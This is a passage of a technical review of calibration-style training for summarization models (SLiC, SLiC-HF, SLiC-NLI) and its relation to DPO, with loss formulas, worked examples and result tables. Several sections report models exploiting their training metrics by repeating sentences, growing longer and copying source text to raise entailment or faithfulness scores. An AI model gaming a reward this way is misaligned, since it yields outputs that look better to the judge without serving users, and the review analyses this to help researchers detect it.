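The ranking was still far from reliable. Among 16 of the model's own candidates for the same article, the average rank correlation between probability and ROUGE-1 rose only from 0.05 to 0.18. Choosing between the best and worst candidates is much easier than ordering all of them. Token-level expected calibration error fell from 0.41 to 0.27, but the model remained overconfident, with average confidence of 67% and accuracy of 43%.

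### The SLiC procedure

Zhao and colleagues turned the idea into a separate training stage, which they named sequence likelihood calibration, or SLiC. It has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on inputs and references in the ordinary way.
2. Use the fine-tuned model to generate several candidates for every training input.
3. Score each candidate by its similarity to the reference.
4. Continue training on a calibration loss, which compares the candidates, plus $\lambda$ times a regularisation loss, which keeps the model close to where it started.

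The model generates all the candidates before the last step begins. Reinforcement learning is slower because the model has to keep generating new outputs as it changes.

For the scoring, Zhao and colleagues used the model's own hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token before predicting the next one. For each span of $n$ tokens in the candidate, the method finds the most similar span in the reference and averages the similarities:

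$$P_n = \frac{1}{|\hat{e}|} \sum_i \max_j \; \hat{e}_{i:i+n}^{\top}\, \bar{e}_{j:j+n}.$$

Here $\hat{e}$ contains the candidate's hidden states and $\bar{e}$ the reference's. $P_n$ is a kind of precision, which is low if the candidate contains material with no counterpart in the reference. Swapping the two texts gives a recall, $R_n$, which is low if the candidate leaves something out. The final score is the sum of $2P_nR_n/(P_n+R_n)$ over spans of 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens. Computing this score doesn't require a second model, and because the score differs from ROUGE, the model isn't trained directly on the metric used to evaluate it. But the score still rewards similarity to a reference rather than truth.

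### Four ways to compare candidates

Zhao and colleagues tried four calibration losses. In the table, $\ell$ is a candidate's log-probability, $s$ is its similarity score, and $\delta$ sets the required gap. + and − mark the better and worse candidate of a pair, and $i$ and $j$ number the candidates from best to worst. The last column applies each loss to three invented candidates with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 and log-probabilities of −14, −12 and −13, except that the two pairwise losses use only the first two candidates. $\delta$ is 10 for the margin loss and 1 for the rank and list-wise losses.

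| Loss | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | $\max(0,\; \delta - \ell_+ + \ell_-)$ | 3 |
| Margin | $\max(0,\; \delta(s_+ - s_-) - \ell_+ + \ell_-)$ | 4 |
| List-wise rank | $\sum_{i<j} \max(0,\; \delta(j-i) - \ell_i + \ell_j)$ | 6 |
| Expected reward | $-\sum_i s_i\, e^{\ell_i} / \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$ | −0.59 |

The rank loss requires the same gap for every pair of candidates, whereas the margin loss requires a larger gap when the candidates differ more in quality. The list-wise loss is the one used in BRIO. The expected-reward loss rescales the candidates' probabilities to sum to one and maximises the average score weighted by those probabilities. In the example, that average is 0.59 because most of the probability is on the middling candidate, and it would be 0.8 if the best candidate had all of it.

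The rank loss shows most clearly how this differs from ordinary calibration. The good output in the example has a log-probability of −14 and the bad one −12, so the bad one is about seven times as probable. With a margin of 1, the loss is 1 + 14 − 12 = 3. If training moves them to −12.5 and −13.5 respectively, the loss becomes 1 + 12.5 − 13.5 = 0, and the pair has no further effect on training.

The good output's probability is then $e^{-12.5}$, or about 0.000004. The model has ranked the pair correctly, but that doesn't mean the good output has a 0.0004% chance of being right. The loss would also be zero for log-probabilities of −40 and −41, because it depends only on their difference.

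The regularisation loss limits how far the probabilities can drift. Zhao and colleagues tested two versions, both computed on the tokens $\bar{y}_t$ of the reference:

$$L_{\mathrm{ce}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(\bar{y}_t), \qquad L_{\mathrm{kl}} = \sum_t p_\theta(\bar{y}_t) \log \frac{p_\theta(\bar{y}_t)}{p_{\mathrm{ft}}(\bar{y}_t)}.$$

Each probability is conditional on the input and the preceding reference tokens. The first formula, cross-entropy, is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, so it keeps the reference probable. The second, based on KL divergence, penalises the current model $p_\theta$ for moving away from the fine-tuned model $p_{\mathrm{ft}}$.

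### What mattered in the summarization experiments

Zhao and colleagues varied one part of the method at a time, using a 500-million-parameter version of PEGASUS, Google's summarization model. They tested it on four datasets: two of news articles, one of Reddit posts and one of chat conversations. The table gives the improvement in average ROUGE over the fine-tuned model. Other settings differed from row to row, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

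| What varied | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Calibration loss | Rank 4.27%, margin 3.63%, list-wise 3.49%, expected reward 3.47% |
| Regularisation | KL divergence 4.09%, cross-entropy 4.06%, none 3.48% |
| Similarity score | ROUGE 3.26%, hidden states 3.20%, token embeddings without context 1.64% |
| How the candidates were generated | Beam search 3.70%, nucleus (top-p) sampling 3.51%, diverse beam search 3.26% |
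| How the fine-tuned starting point was chosen | Perplexity 4.93%, ROUGE 3.96% |

The rank loss did best, which Zhao and colleagues take as evidence that the order of the candidates matters more than their exact scores. But all four losses helped, and the best beat the worst by only about a quarter of a ROUGE point. The dataset mattered more than the choice of loss, as the rank loss improved the average score by about 11% on the Reddit posts and 2% on the BBC articles.

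About 85% of the gain remained without regularisation. This is probably because pairs stop affecting the rank loss once the gap between them is large enough, so the loss does little to push the model far from its starting point. Liu, Zhao and colleagues later dropped the regularisation term in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) because it didn't significantly improve their results.

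The choice of starting model made a larger difference than the choice of loss. Starting from the model with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one that best predicted held-out text, gave a larger improvement than starting from the model whose summaries scored highest on ROUGE.

Calibration also made some of the usual decoding corrections unnecessary. Without length normalisation, the fine-tuned model's average score fell by 5.15%. The calibrated model's improvement over the fine-tuned model hardly changed, at 3.31% without length normalisation and 3.42% with it. This makes sense because the SLiC losses compare total log-probabilities, so a good long summary has to become more probable than a bad short one. Repetition also became rarer. On Reddit posts, the fine-tuned model with length normalisation repeated words or phrases back to back in 0.90% of its summaries, while the calibrated model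 without length normalisation did so in 0.03%.

After this training, searching more thoroughly for the most probable summary produced better summaries, because high probability had become a better sign of quality. Zhao and colleagues found that quality kept rising as they increased the number of decoding candidates to 20, although the gains became small after about 10. When the number of beams increased from 4 to 100, BRIO's ROUGE-1 rose from 47.8 to 48.2, while BART's fell from 44.3 to 42.8.

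The improvement persisted in models from 50 million to 2 billion parameters, and a small calibrated model with more candidates sometimes beat a larger one that used more computation. In the largest model, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.3 to 48.0 on CNN and Daily Mail articles but only from 49.6 to 49.8 on BBC articles. The calibrated model used ten beams in this comparison and the fine-tuned model used five, so the training may not account for all of the gain.

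All these results are based on similarity to a reference. A summary that says someone was "mauled to death" could share most of its words with a reference saying that the person survived. In BRIO's tests, training with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context, also improved ROUGE, and training with ROUGE improved BERTScore, so the gains did not seem to come from exploiting the weaknesses of one metric.

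### Choosing the candidates

A ranking loss can teach a model only about differences that appear among the candidate outputs it ranks. *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* (Adams, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of choosing those candidates for summaries of hospital records, chemistry papers and biomedical papers. These texts are so long that only four candidates per document fit in memory, so each method selects four from a pool of 20.

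They conclude that the candidates should differ widely in quality and that the model's existing ranking of them should not be too far from the metric's. But choosing four candidates at random worked about as well, improving relevance (a combination of ROUGE and BERTScore) by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, the same as choosing the sets with the largest differences. Using four candidates of average quality improved relevance by only 0.02. Random selection probably works because it usually includes some variety.

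Training for relevance did little to improve faithfulness to the source, and on the chemistry papers most of the selection methods reduced it. The choice of metric therefore matters. *BRIDO* (2025) keeps BRIO's loss but ranks candidates by their similarity to one another, on the assumption that a made-up detail is unlikely to appear in most of them. Another option is to rank candidates by an entailment score.

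### Human preferences as the metric

The ranking can also be based on human judgments. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used 64,000 human judgments about which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better. An 11-billion-parameter model was trained to predict these judgments, and did so with 73% accuracy on held-out pairs. This model then compared eight candidate summaries of each post in a knockout tournament, and the winner and loser of each match became a pair for the rank loss, with a margin of 1.

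The following table shows how often the ranking model preferred a system's summaries to the human-written references. The summarization model had 770 million parameters.

| Training | Preferred to the reference |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 45% |
| Further fine-tuning on the best of eight candidates | 65% |
| Rank loss on the original human judgments | 83% |
| Rank loss on the model's own ranked candidates | 86% |

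Learning from worse summaries as well as better ones evidently helped. But the same ranking model judged the results and supplied the training pairs for the last row, so the percentages may be too high. The human evaluation is better evidence. People compared the reference with summaries from three of the systems for 100 posts, and chose the SLiC-HF summary 73% of the time and the reference 13%. They judged 96.6% of the SLiC-HF summaries factual, compared with 94.9% for fine-tuning alone, a difference too small to mean much with 100 posts.

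The summaries also grew from about 24 words to 38. When the rank loss used the original human judgments, which concerned other models' summaries, the length kept rising throughout training. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues therefore compared summaries of similar length and found that people still preferred SLiC-HF to fine-tuning. SLiC-HF won 66% of comparisons against a 6-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, but the two were about equal after controlling for length. SLiC-HF is simpler, though, and needs about a quarter as much memory for model parameters during training. Increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 64 made almost no difference.

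### The link to direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared the same year, became the better-known method. With $y_+$ for the preferred output of a pair and $y_-$ for the rejected one, its loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right).$$

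Here $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the fine-tuned model before preference training, and $\beta$ is a constant. Liu, Zhao and colleagues show that DPO amounts to logistic regression on the preference pairs, while SLiC is almost a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss is zero for examples it already separates by a wide enough margin. DPO's smooth loss never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the two outputs in a pair even when the model ranks them correctly.

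SLiC's loss compares the probabilities of the two outputs, whereas DPO's compares how much each probability has changed from the reference model's. The "hinge" option in TRL, a widely used training library, combines the two approaches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents this option as SLiC-HF, but the option's formula includes the reference model, so it is DPO with SLiC's type of loss. SimPO, a later variant of DPO, removes the reference model, divides each log-probability by length and adds a fixed margin, which makes its loss similar to a smooth version of BRIO's.

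The earlier example shows why the reference model matters. Suppose it gives the good output a log-probability of −14 and the bad one −12, and DPO moves them to −13.5 and −12.5. The DPO loss falls because the good output has become more probable relative to the bad one than it was under the reference model. Yet the bad output is still almost three times as probable as the good one, and SLiC's rank loss would be 2.

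Both outputs can even become less probable. If the log-probabilities fell to −20 and −25, the DPO loss would be lower still, although the good output would be about 400 times less probable than before. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a correct DPO comparison doesn't imply that the preferred answer is the more probable one, or that its probability has risen. SLiC's rank loss would also be zero at −20 and −25, but widening the gap beyond the margin doesn't reduce that loss further.

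*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which GPT-2 Medium, a small model, was trained 1,000 times on the same 100 pairs. The average log-probability of the preferred answers fell from −247 to −308, while that of the rejected answers fell from −259 to −437. The gap grew from 12 to 129, but the preferred answers became more than $10^{26}$ times less probable. The lost probability must have moved to other outputs, which nobody had judged. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) argues that this makes DPO a poor fit for reasoning problems, where making a wrong answer less probable isn't enough unless the right one becomes more probable.

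Human preferences may also not fit a single score. Under DPO's assumptions, if the log-odds of preferring A to B and of preferring B to C are both 1, the log-odds of preferring A to C must be 2. Wills and colleagues prove that when preferences break this rule, a larger model can't remove the resulting error. ROUGE gives each summary a single number, so its rankings are always consistent, but a group of people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

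### How often do preference-trained models rank the preferred answer higher?

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer a higher probability. Most of the preference-trained models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. On AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and answers, four models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored only 40–42%. Preferred answers are often longer, which lowers their total probability, but length normalisation raised these four scores only to 53–54%. Perfect training would typically have given at least 93%, even without length normalisation.

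DPO mostly widened the gap on pairs that were already in the right order. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs by the time the loss on held-out pairs was lowest.

Chen and colleagues trace this to the reference model. They prove that if the reference model gives the wrong answer a log-probability $c$ higher than the right one, DPO corrects the order only when the loss on that pair falls below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 2$, as in the example, the loss only has to fall below 0.60. But $c$ can be much larger for long answers, and at $c = 50$ the loss has to fall below 0.007. The pairs that were hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones.

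*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) reported higher accuracies with newer models. On UltraFeedback, the source of the training prompts, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B models scored 65–82% after DPO and 78–84% after SimPO. On a harder test, RM-Bench, the DPO models averaged 53–56%. They did well when the better answer also had the better style, but scored only 13–19% when it had the worse style. The models had apparently learned to favour good style over good content, as an ordinary language model favours fluent text. These results aren't directly comparable with Chen and colleagues', because *AMaPO* treats the order of length-normalised scores as equivalent to the order of the probabilities, which it isn't when the answers differ in length.

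BRIO's 79.6% is higher than most of these figures, but its task was easier. The task was to compare the best and worst of a model's own summaries, as scored by the metric used in training. Human preferences are noisier, and the answers being compared often come from other models. SLiC has the advantage of comparing probabilities directly, but this didn't make it better than DPO for chat. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to general instructions, Deng and colleagues found that SLiC had a lower length-adjusted win rate than DPO in all four of their setups. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, which started at 26%, SLiC reached 27% and DPO reached 40%.

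Higher ranking accuracy doesn't always mean better answers. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with DPO, its ranking accuracy and the win rate of its own answers rose together at first. As the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. They suggest that widening the gap between the two answers in each fixed pair eventually damages the writing ability the model gained in its original training.

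## What did training for source consistency achieve in summarization?

Training a summarization model to prefer summaries that the source supports made its output much more faithful on one dataset, but changed little on four others. The method, which Zablotskaia and colleagues call SLiC-NLI, is the SLiC procedure from the previous section with an entailment score in place of similarity to a reference. The large gain was on BBC news articles, where the share of summaries that human raters judged factual rose from 67% to 85%. The model's probabilities also predicted consistency better, though still weakly. The drawbacks were more copying from the source and, on some datasets, longer and more repetitive summaries.

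### How an NLI model scores a summary

An NLI model compares two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It gives separate probabilities that the premise entails, contradicts, or is neutral about the hypothesis (*FENICE*, 2024). For example, if an article reports that a teenager died in hospital after a stabbing, it entails "a teenager has died", contradicts "the victim is recovering", and is neutral about "a 16-year-old has died".

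For an entailment score, the source is the premise and the summary is the hypothesis. The example summary that calls the victim 16 should get a low score even if the victim was 16, because the article doesn't give an age. SLiC-NLI uses the scorer described in *TRUE* (2022), an 11-billion-parameter T5 model fine-tuned on Adversarial NLI. People wrote the examples in that dataset to fool earlier models.

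This scorer processes the whole source and summary together and returns a single number. Other scorers split the texts up. *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (2022) describes one that matches each summary sentence to the source passage that best supports it, then takes either the average or the minimum of the sentence scores. With the minimum, one invented sentence is enough to give a long summary a low score.

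NLI models did poorly on this task at first. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) describes an earlier study that tried reranking summaries by entailment and concluded that ready-made NLI models do not transfer well to the task. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, gives two reasons. Most NLI datasets have premises of one or a few sentences, much shorter than a news article. The models also rely on shortcuts such as word overlap, so they may accept a summary because it shares many words with the source. Larger NLI models later agreed much better with human ratings, but a bias towards overlap would be a serious problem if another model were trained to maximise the NLI score.

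### Why similarity to a reference was not enough

BRIO and the original SLiC rank candidates by their similarity to a human-written reference, which did little to improve consistency. On XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, SLiC raised the average entailment score only from 48.5% to 51.9%. BRIO's summaries scored 49.8%, below the 54.0% for PEGASUS without this training.

Part of the problem is that the reference summaries themselves contain details missing from the articles. In *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, King, Shen and colleagues (2022) checked 20 XSum references by hand and found that the article didn't directly support about 18% of their words. For CNN/DailyMail, a dataset of news articles with bullet-point summaries, the figure was about 2%. In one XSum example, the reference says that a football club has signed the striker Brian Graham on a free transfer.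 The article doesn't mention his first name, his position or the lack of a fee. BART's summary had the same structure, but called him Scott and said he was a midfielder signed on loan.

King and colleagues explain this error in terms of probability. In a sample of 43 summaries about player signings, 88% gave the player's position. Suppose a model has learned this pattern and is summarizing an article that doesn't mention the position. It gives "midfielder" a probability of 0.35 and leaving the position out a probability of 0.12. The most probable summary therefore includes the guess, even though the guess is more likely to be wrong than right. This account is simplified, but it shows how a model can match its training data well and still give an invented detail a higher probability than leaving the detail out.

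### The SLiC-NLI experiments

Zablotskaia and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, separately on each of five datasets: XSum, CNN/DailyMail, SAMSum (chat conversations), ForumSum (internet forum discussions) and RedditTIFU (personal stories). They then applied the rest of the SLiC procedure to each fine-tuned model, using the rank loss on randomly chosen pairs of candidates and the KL version of the regularisation loss.

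SLiC-NLI uses the NLI model only during training, whereas a system that reranks candidate summaries by entailment has to run a second model for every new article.

The next table shows the results on the test sets before and after this training. The human raters were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, and the last column shows how they judged the human-written references.

| Dataset | Entailment score | Judged factual | Quality, out of 5 | References judged factual |
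|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 48.5% → 80.0% | 67% → 85% | 2.96 → 3.43 | 60% |
| SAMSum | 73.0% → 86.6% | 88% → 93% | 3.41 → 3.94 | 94% |
| RedditTIFU | 69.1% → 85.8% | 88% → 91% | 3.19 → 3.18 | 79% |
| ForumSum | 73.0% → 78.3% | 92% → 89% | 3.46 → 3.44 | 97% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 92.6% → 94.6% | 98% → 98% | 3.62 → 3.70 | 97% |

On XSum, SLiC-NLI produced factual summaries more often than CLIFF and FROST, two systems designed for factuality, whose summaries raters judged factual 69% and 76% of the time. In one example, an article reports that police have charged a man over "suspicious incidents" in and around Aberdeen. The fine-tuned model's summary gave his age as 49 and listed rape among the charges, neither of which was in the article. After SLiC-NLI training, the summary mentioned only the suspicious incidents and where they took place.

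The results on the other four datasets are less convincing. In the paper's own ratings, the share of ForumSum summaries judged factual fell by three points, and quality fell very slightly on both ForumSum and RedditTIFU. These ratings contradict the paper's statement that calibration consistently improved quality and factuality. CNN/DailyMail had almost no room for improvement. Nearly all of its candidate summaries already had high entailment scores, so there were also few bad examples for the rank loss to use.

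XSum had by far the most room for improvement. Its fine-tuned model was wrong a third of the time, and raters trusted the reference summaries even less. I therefore expect its 18-point gain to be near the most this method can achieve, rather than typical.

 

### Did the probabilities become more reliable?

The paper also claims that calibration significantly increased the models' reliability, because their probabilities matched the entailment scores better. The evidence is a set of correlations on an unnamed dataset, using beam search with 15 beams. Over all the beam outputs, the Spearman rank correlation between log-probability and entailment rose from 0.158 to 0.312 (printed in the table as 1.58 and 3.12, with a scale factor of one tenth). Giving the calibration loss less weight produced smaller increases, which is good evidence that the training caused the change.

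A correlation of 0.31 between output probability and entailment score is still low. If the two followed a joint normal distribution after suitable rescaling, the more probable of two random outputs would have the higher entailment score about 61% of the time, up from 55% before training. Training helped, but a user who discarded improbable summaries would still lose many good ones and keep many bad ones.

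The correlation among final summaries, with one per article, rose from 0.145 to 0.294. This is the most useful figure because users need to compare summaries of different articles to decide which ones to check. Training improved this comparison even though the rank loss compares only candidates for the same article.

Length may have weakened these correlations, because longer summaries have lower total log-probabilities but slightly higher entailment scores. But the correlations use the same NLI score as the training, not human judgments, so they support only a modest claim about ranking.

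Six months earlier, in their benchmark of uncertainty methods, Zablotskaia and colleagues had tried to improve summarization probabilities without a ranking loss. They tested several ways of averaging predictions on a 220-million-parameter T5 model. Monte Carlo dropout averages ten runs with random parts of the network switched off, and a deep ensemble averages ten separately trained models. They also tested SNGP, which changes the last layer so that the model's confidence reflects how far an input is from the training data.

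To measure discrimination, they counted a summary as good if its ROUGE-1 score was above 40, then calculated how well the model's probabilities separated good summaries from bad ones.

| Method | AUROC, XSum | AUROC, CNN/DailyMail | AUROC, RedditTIFU | Average ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary T5 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 36.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 35.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 36.5 |
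| Deep ensemble with SNGP | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 36.9 |

On RedditTIFU, dropout gave the most informative probabilities but made the summaries noticeably worse, with ROUGE-1 falling from 26.1 to 24.3. Ensembles improved the summaries but didn't help discrimination on CNN/DailyMail, perhaps because a single model was already fairly well calibrated on this easier task. Average token-level ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.48 with dropout and stayed at 0.61 with the deep ensemble, so the models remained badly overconfident about individual tokens.

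The benchmark paper concluded that these effects were too weak to change the reliability of language models on a large scale. It suggested that the cause was ordinary training on one reference per text, which SLiC-NLI changes. But the two studies can't be compared directly, because one measured similarity to references and the other measured entailment.

### Copying, length and repetition

The entailment score measures whether the source supports a summary, not whether the summary is short, readable or informative. A summary consisting of one unimportant sentence copied from the article should score very well. Repetition also doesn't lower the score, because the source supports a repeated sentence equally well each time.

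Zablotskaia and colleagues noticed that entailment scores rose slightly with length, and that large increases in length often came from repeating the same sentences, which they describe as a way for the model to cheat. *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem in a model trained to summarise speech, which sometimes produced repetitive phrases that its teacher model still scored highly.

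They therefore added a length term, which compares a candidate $\hat{y}$ with the reference $\bar{y}$:

$$f_{\mathrm{len}}(\hat{y}) = 1 - \left|\,1 - \frac{\mathrm{length}(\hat{y})}{\mathrm{length}(\bar{y})}\,\right|.$$

The calibration loss multiplies each candidate's log-probability by this number and by a constant weight. If the reference has 20 words, a 20-word candidate gets a value of 1, a 30-word candidate 0.5 and a 40-word candidate 0. This changes how strongly the loss acts on each candidate. When the better candidate in a pair has 30 words, training raises its log-probability half as strongly as if it had 20. At 40 words the push disappears, and beyond that it reverses, so the model learns to avoid very long summaries even if the source supports them. (Taken literally, the formula also raises the probability of the worse candidate if that one is more than twice the reference's length,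 but such candidates should be rare.)

Each cell in the table below gives results for the fine-tuned model, SLiC-NLI without the length term, and SLiC-NLI with it, in that order. ROUGE-2 counts the word pairs that a summary shares with the reference.

| Dataset | ROUGE-2 | Words per summary | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 22.1 → 16.4 → 18.9 | 17.8 → 18.6 → 15.7 | 0.4% → 0.6% → 0.3% |
| SAMSum | 26.4 → 22.6 → 25.4 | 18.6 → 30.0 → 20.6 | 2.0% → 5.3% → 1.7% |
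| RedditTIFU | 9.2 → 9.0 → 9.4 | 14.5 → 18.9 → 15.4 | 0.7% → 3.8% → 2.2% |
| ForumSum | 19.3 → 19.2 → 20.2 | 31.7 → 38.1 → 30.6 | 7.9% → 18.5% → 8.6% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 20.9 → 19.5 → 19.8 | 51.1 → 66.5 → 63.6 | 2.7% → 15.7% → 6.1% |

The length term removed most of the extra length and repetition in summaries of conversations and forum discussions. On ForumSum, factuality had fallen three points without the term, but with it rose two points, from 92% to 94%. The term was less effective on CNN/DailyMail, where repetition was still more than twice its original level.

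It also lost some of the benefits. The entailment score on XSum fell from 80.0% to 74.2%, and the share judged factual fell from 85% to 82%. The quality rating on XSum fell from 3.43 to 3.21, losing about half of the original improvement. On SAMSum it fell from 3.94 to 3.54, leaving a quarter of the gain. Raters seem to have liked the longer chat summaries partly because they contained more detail.

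The drop in ROUGE-2 on XSum is hard to interpret because the references contain so many unsupported details. One article about a fatal stabbing calls the victim a teenager, while its reference summary calls him a 16-year-old boy. The fine-tuned model also wrote "16-year-old boy", which ROUGE counts as a match. SLiC-NLI wrote "a teenager", which does not match, although its summary was the one the article supported. King and colleagues saw a smaller effect of the same kind with PINOCCHIO, their decoding method, which blocks words that seem unsupported by the source. It raised the average human rating for consistency on XSum from 3.91 to 4.19 out of 5, partly by declining to summarise some articles, while ROUGE-2 fell from 20.7 to 19.6 on the articles it did summarise.

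ROUGE-2 probably dropped on SAMSum mainly because the summaries had become too long, since the length term restored most of the loss. Unreliable references can't explain the drop, because raters judged 94% of SAMSum's references factual.

Copying increased on every dataset. On XSum's validation set, the share of a summary's words that came from the article rose from 73.4% to 83.0%, and the length term barely changed this. Some of the increase is desirable, since replacing an invented age or charge with a word from the article counts as copying. But the score also rewards a model for reusing the article's phrasing when a paraphrase would be clearer, especially if the NLI model relies on word overlap. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, but comparing SLiC-NLI with a simpler system that copies just as much could.

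With a weight of 0.01 on the log-probabilities, training for source consistency raised the validation entailment score on XSum from 53.0% to 56.4%, while ROUGE-2 stayed at about 22. Raising the weight to 0.1 gave an entailment score of 74.3% but a ROUGE-2 of 19.2, so most of the gain in consistency came with a change in how the summaries were written.

### When the same model trains and judges

The NLI model that ranked the training candidates also produced the reported entailment scores. If it wrongly accepts a certain kind of mistake, training can make that mistake more common while still raising the score. The human ratings are the main check on this, and on XSum they confirm that most of the benefit was real. But on all five datasets, the entailment score rose by more points than the share of summaries that human raters judged factual. On RedditTIFU, the score rose by 17 points and the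 share by three. Because the score is an average probability rather than a share of summaries, the gap doesn't measure exactly how much of the gain came from exploiting the metric. It is still a reason not to rely on the entailment score alone.

Later studies found only a loose connection between entailment scores and human judgment. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reported a moderate correlation for short hotel descriptions and still ranked NLI among the best ready-made measures of faithfulness. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested clinical trial summaries written by three recent language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across 51 annotated summaries, the best NLI score had a correlation of 0.30 with the overall human rating for faithfulness. The correlation was weakest for unsupported claims, which SLiC-NLI aims to remove. The sample is small, and if most of the summaries were good,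 there would have been little variation for any metric to detect.

Using different models for training and evaluation helps. *PrefixNLI* (2025), which checks a summary for inconsistencies as the model writes it, evaluated the finished summaries with a separate entailment model and with GPT-4.1. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) takes another approach, learning from several metrics so that some may correct the errors of others.

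Separate judges may still all favour copied text. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that models writing long answers from retrieved documents exploited faithfulness rewards by copying, and that common defences only moved the problem elsewhere. The paper also cites earlier work in which gains in faithful summarization often came from copying, and in which an entailment reward made summaries less informative. SLiC-NLI's results fit this pattern of increased copying, although its XSum summaries received higher quality ratings.

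### Which examples teach faithfulness?

SLiC-NLI learns from whatever differences exist among a model's own candidates. Adams and colleagues, whose work on relevance was covered in the previous section, also studied how to choose candidates for faithfulness. Their positive examples were the reference and GPT-3's paraphrases of it. To make negative examples, they swapped names and numbers in the reference, or deleted phrases and had a language model fill the gaps. Each selection method chose two positives and two negatives from a pool of 66 candidates per document.

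Training worked best when the positives had low probability under the model and the negatives had high probability. This raised faithfulness, on a combination of automatic metrics, by an average of 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for random selection and 0.08 for the opposite pairing. A model learns little from mistakes it would never make, which may help explain why SLiC-NLI worked on XSum, since its negatives were summaries the model had generated. The comparison is indirect because Adams and colleagues used a loss that separates the hidden states of good and bad summaries instead of ranking their probabilities.

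More faithful summaries were usually less relevant. Trained chemists examined three automatically written abstracts for each of 25 chemistry papers and ranked them for relevance from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). Abstracts from the ordinary fine-tuned model had an average of 3.24 errors and an average rank of 2.04. Those from the model trained for faithfulness had fewer errors, 1.90, but a slightly worse rank, 2.12. Those from the model trained for relevance had the best rank, 1.85, but nearly as many errors as the fine-tuned model's, 3.10.

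Relevance and faithfulness do not have to conflict. When Adams and colleagues trained for relevance using sets of candidate summaries in which the more relevant ones were also more faithful, faithfulness rose by 0.15 standard deviations and relevance by 0.05. The other ways of choosing candidates raised faithfulness by 0.02 and relevance by 0.09 on average.

The study also found that calibration helped most when the references were unreliable. Training for faithfulness raised the faithfulness score by an average of 0.24 standard deviations on hospital records, where the source often doesn't support the reference, compared with 0.07 on chemistry papers and 0.09 on biomedical ones. SLiC-NLI's large gain on XSum fits this pattern. RedditTIFU fits it less well, because the gain there was small even though raters judged only 79% of its references factual.

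### Calibrating the metrics

An average entailment score of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of the summaries are consistent. *Revisiting text decomposition methods* notes that NLI models are generally not well calibrated, so their scores may not work as probabilities. In *BiCon-Gate* (2026), a study of fact-checking in dialogue, temperature scaling the NLI model required a temperature of 4.96. That temperature lowers an entailment probability of 0.99 to 0.59 if the other two labels split the remainder evenly. The right correction also varies by task. *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents* (2023) describes a detector that was better calibrated overall but still poorly calibrated on some.

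*Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization* (Liu, Brahma and Henao, 2026) defines calibration for scores that can take any value between 0 and 1. If a predictor gives a group of summaries a score of 0.85 for conciseness, their average score on the target metric should also be 0.85. The method sorts documents and summaries into clusters of similar content and fits a separate correction for each cluster, since a score of 0.7 may mean something different for a medical text than for a news story.

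The correction uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down. Suppose three summaries have predicted scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and target scores of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. The last two targets are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, and the corrected scores are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7.

In most of the summarization experiments, the target was another model's score, so good calibration meant agreement with that model rather than with people. A smaller test used human ratings of faithfulness as the target. There, the method improved ECE from 0.017 to 0.007 but worsened the Brier score from 0.052 to 0.060. The corrected scores matched the human ratings better on average but were further from the individual ratings. The text reports improvements on all three measures, but the Brier figures contradict this. Liu and colleagues also tested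 an older method that averages scores within bins, which improved ECE to 0.010 and the Brier score to 0.047.

A better calibrated metric would make SLiC-NLI's results easier to interpret but would hardly change the training. Applying one order-preserving correction to all the entailment scores leaves every training pair unchanged, so the model could learn something new only from a metric that ranks summaries differently.

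### What SLiC-NLI left untested

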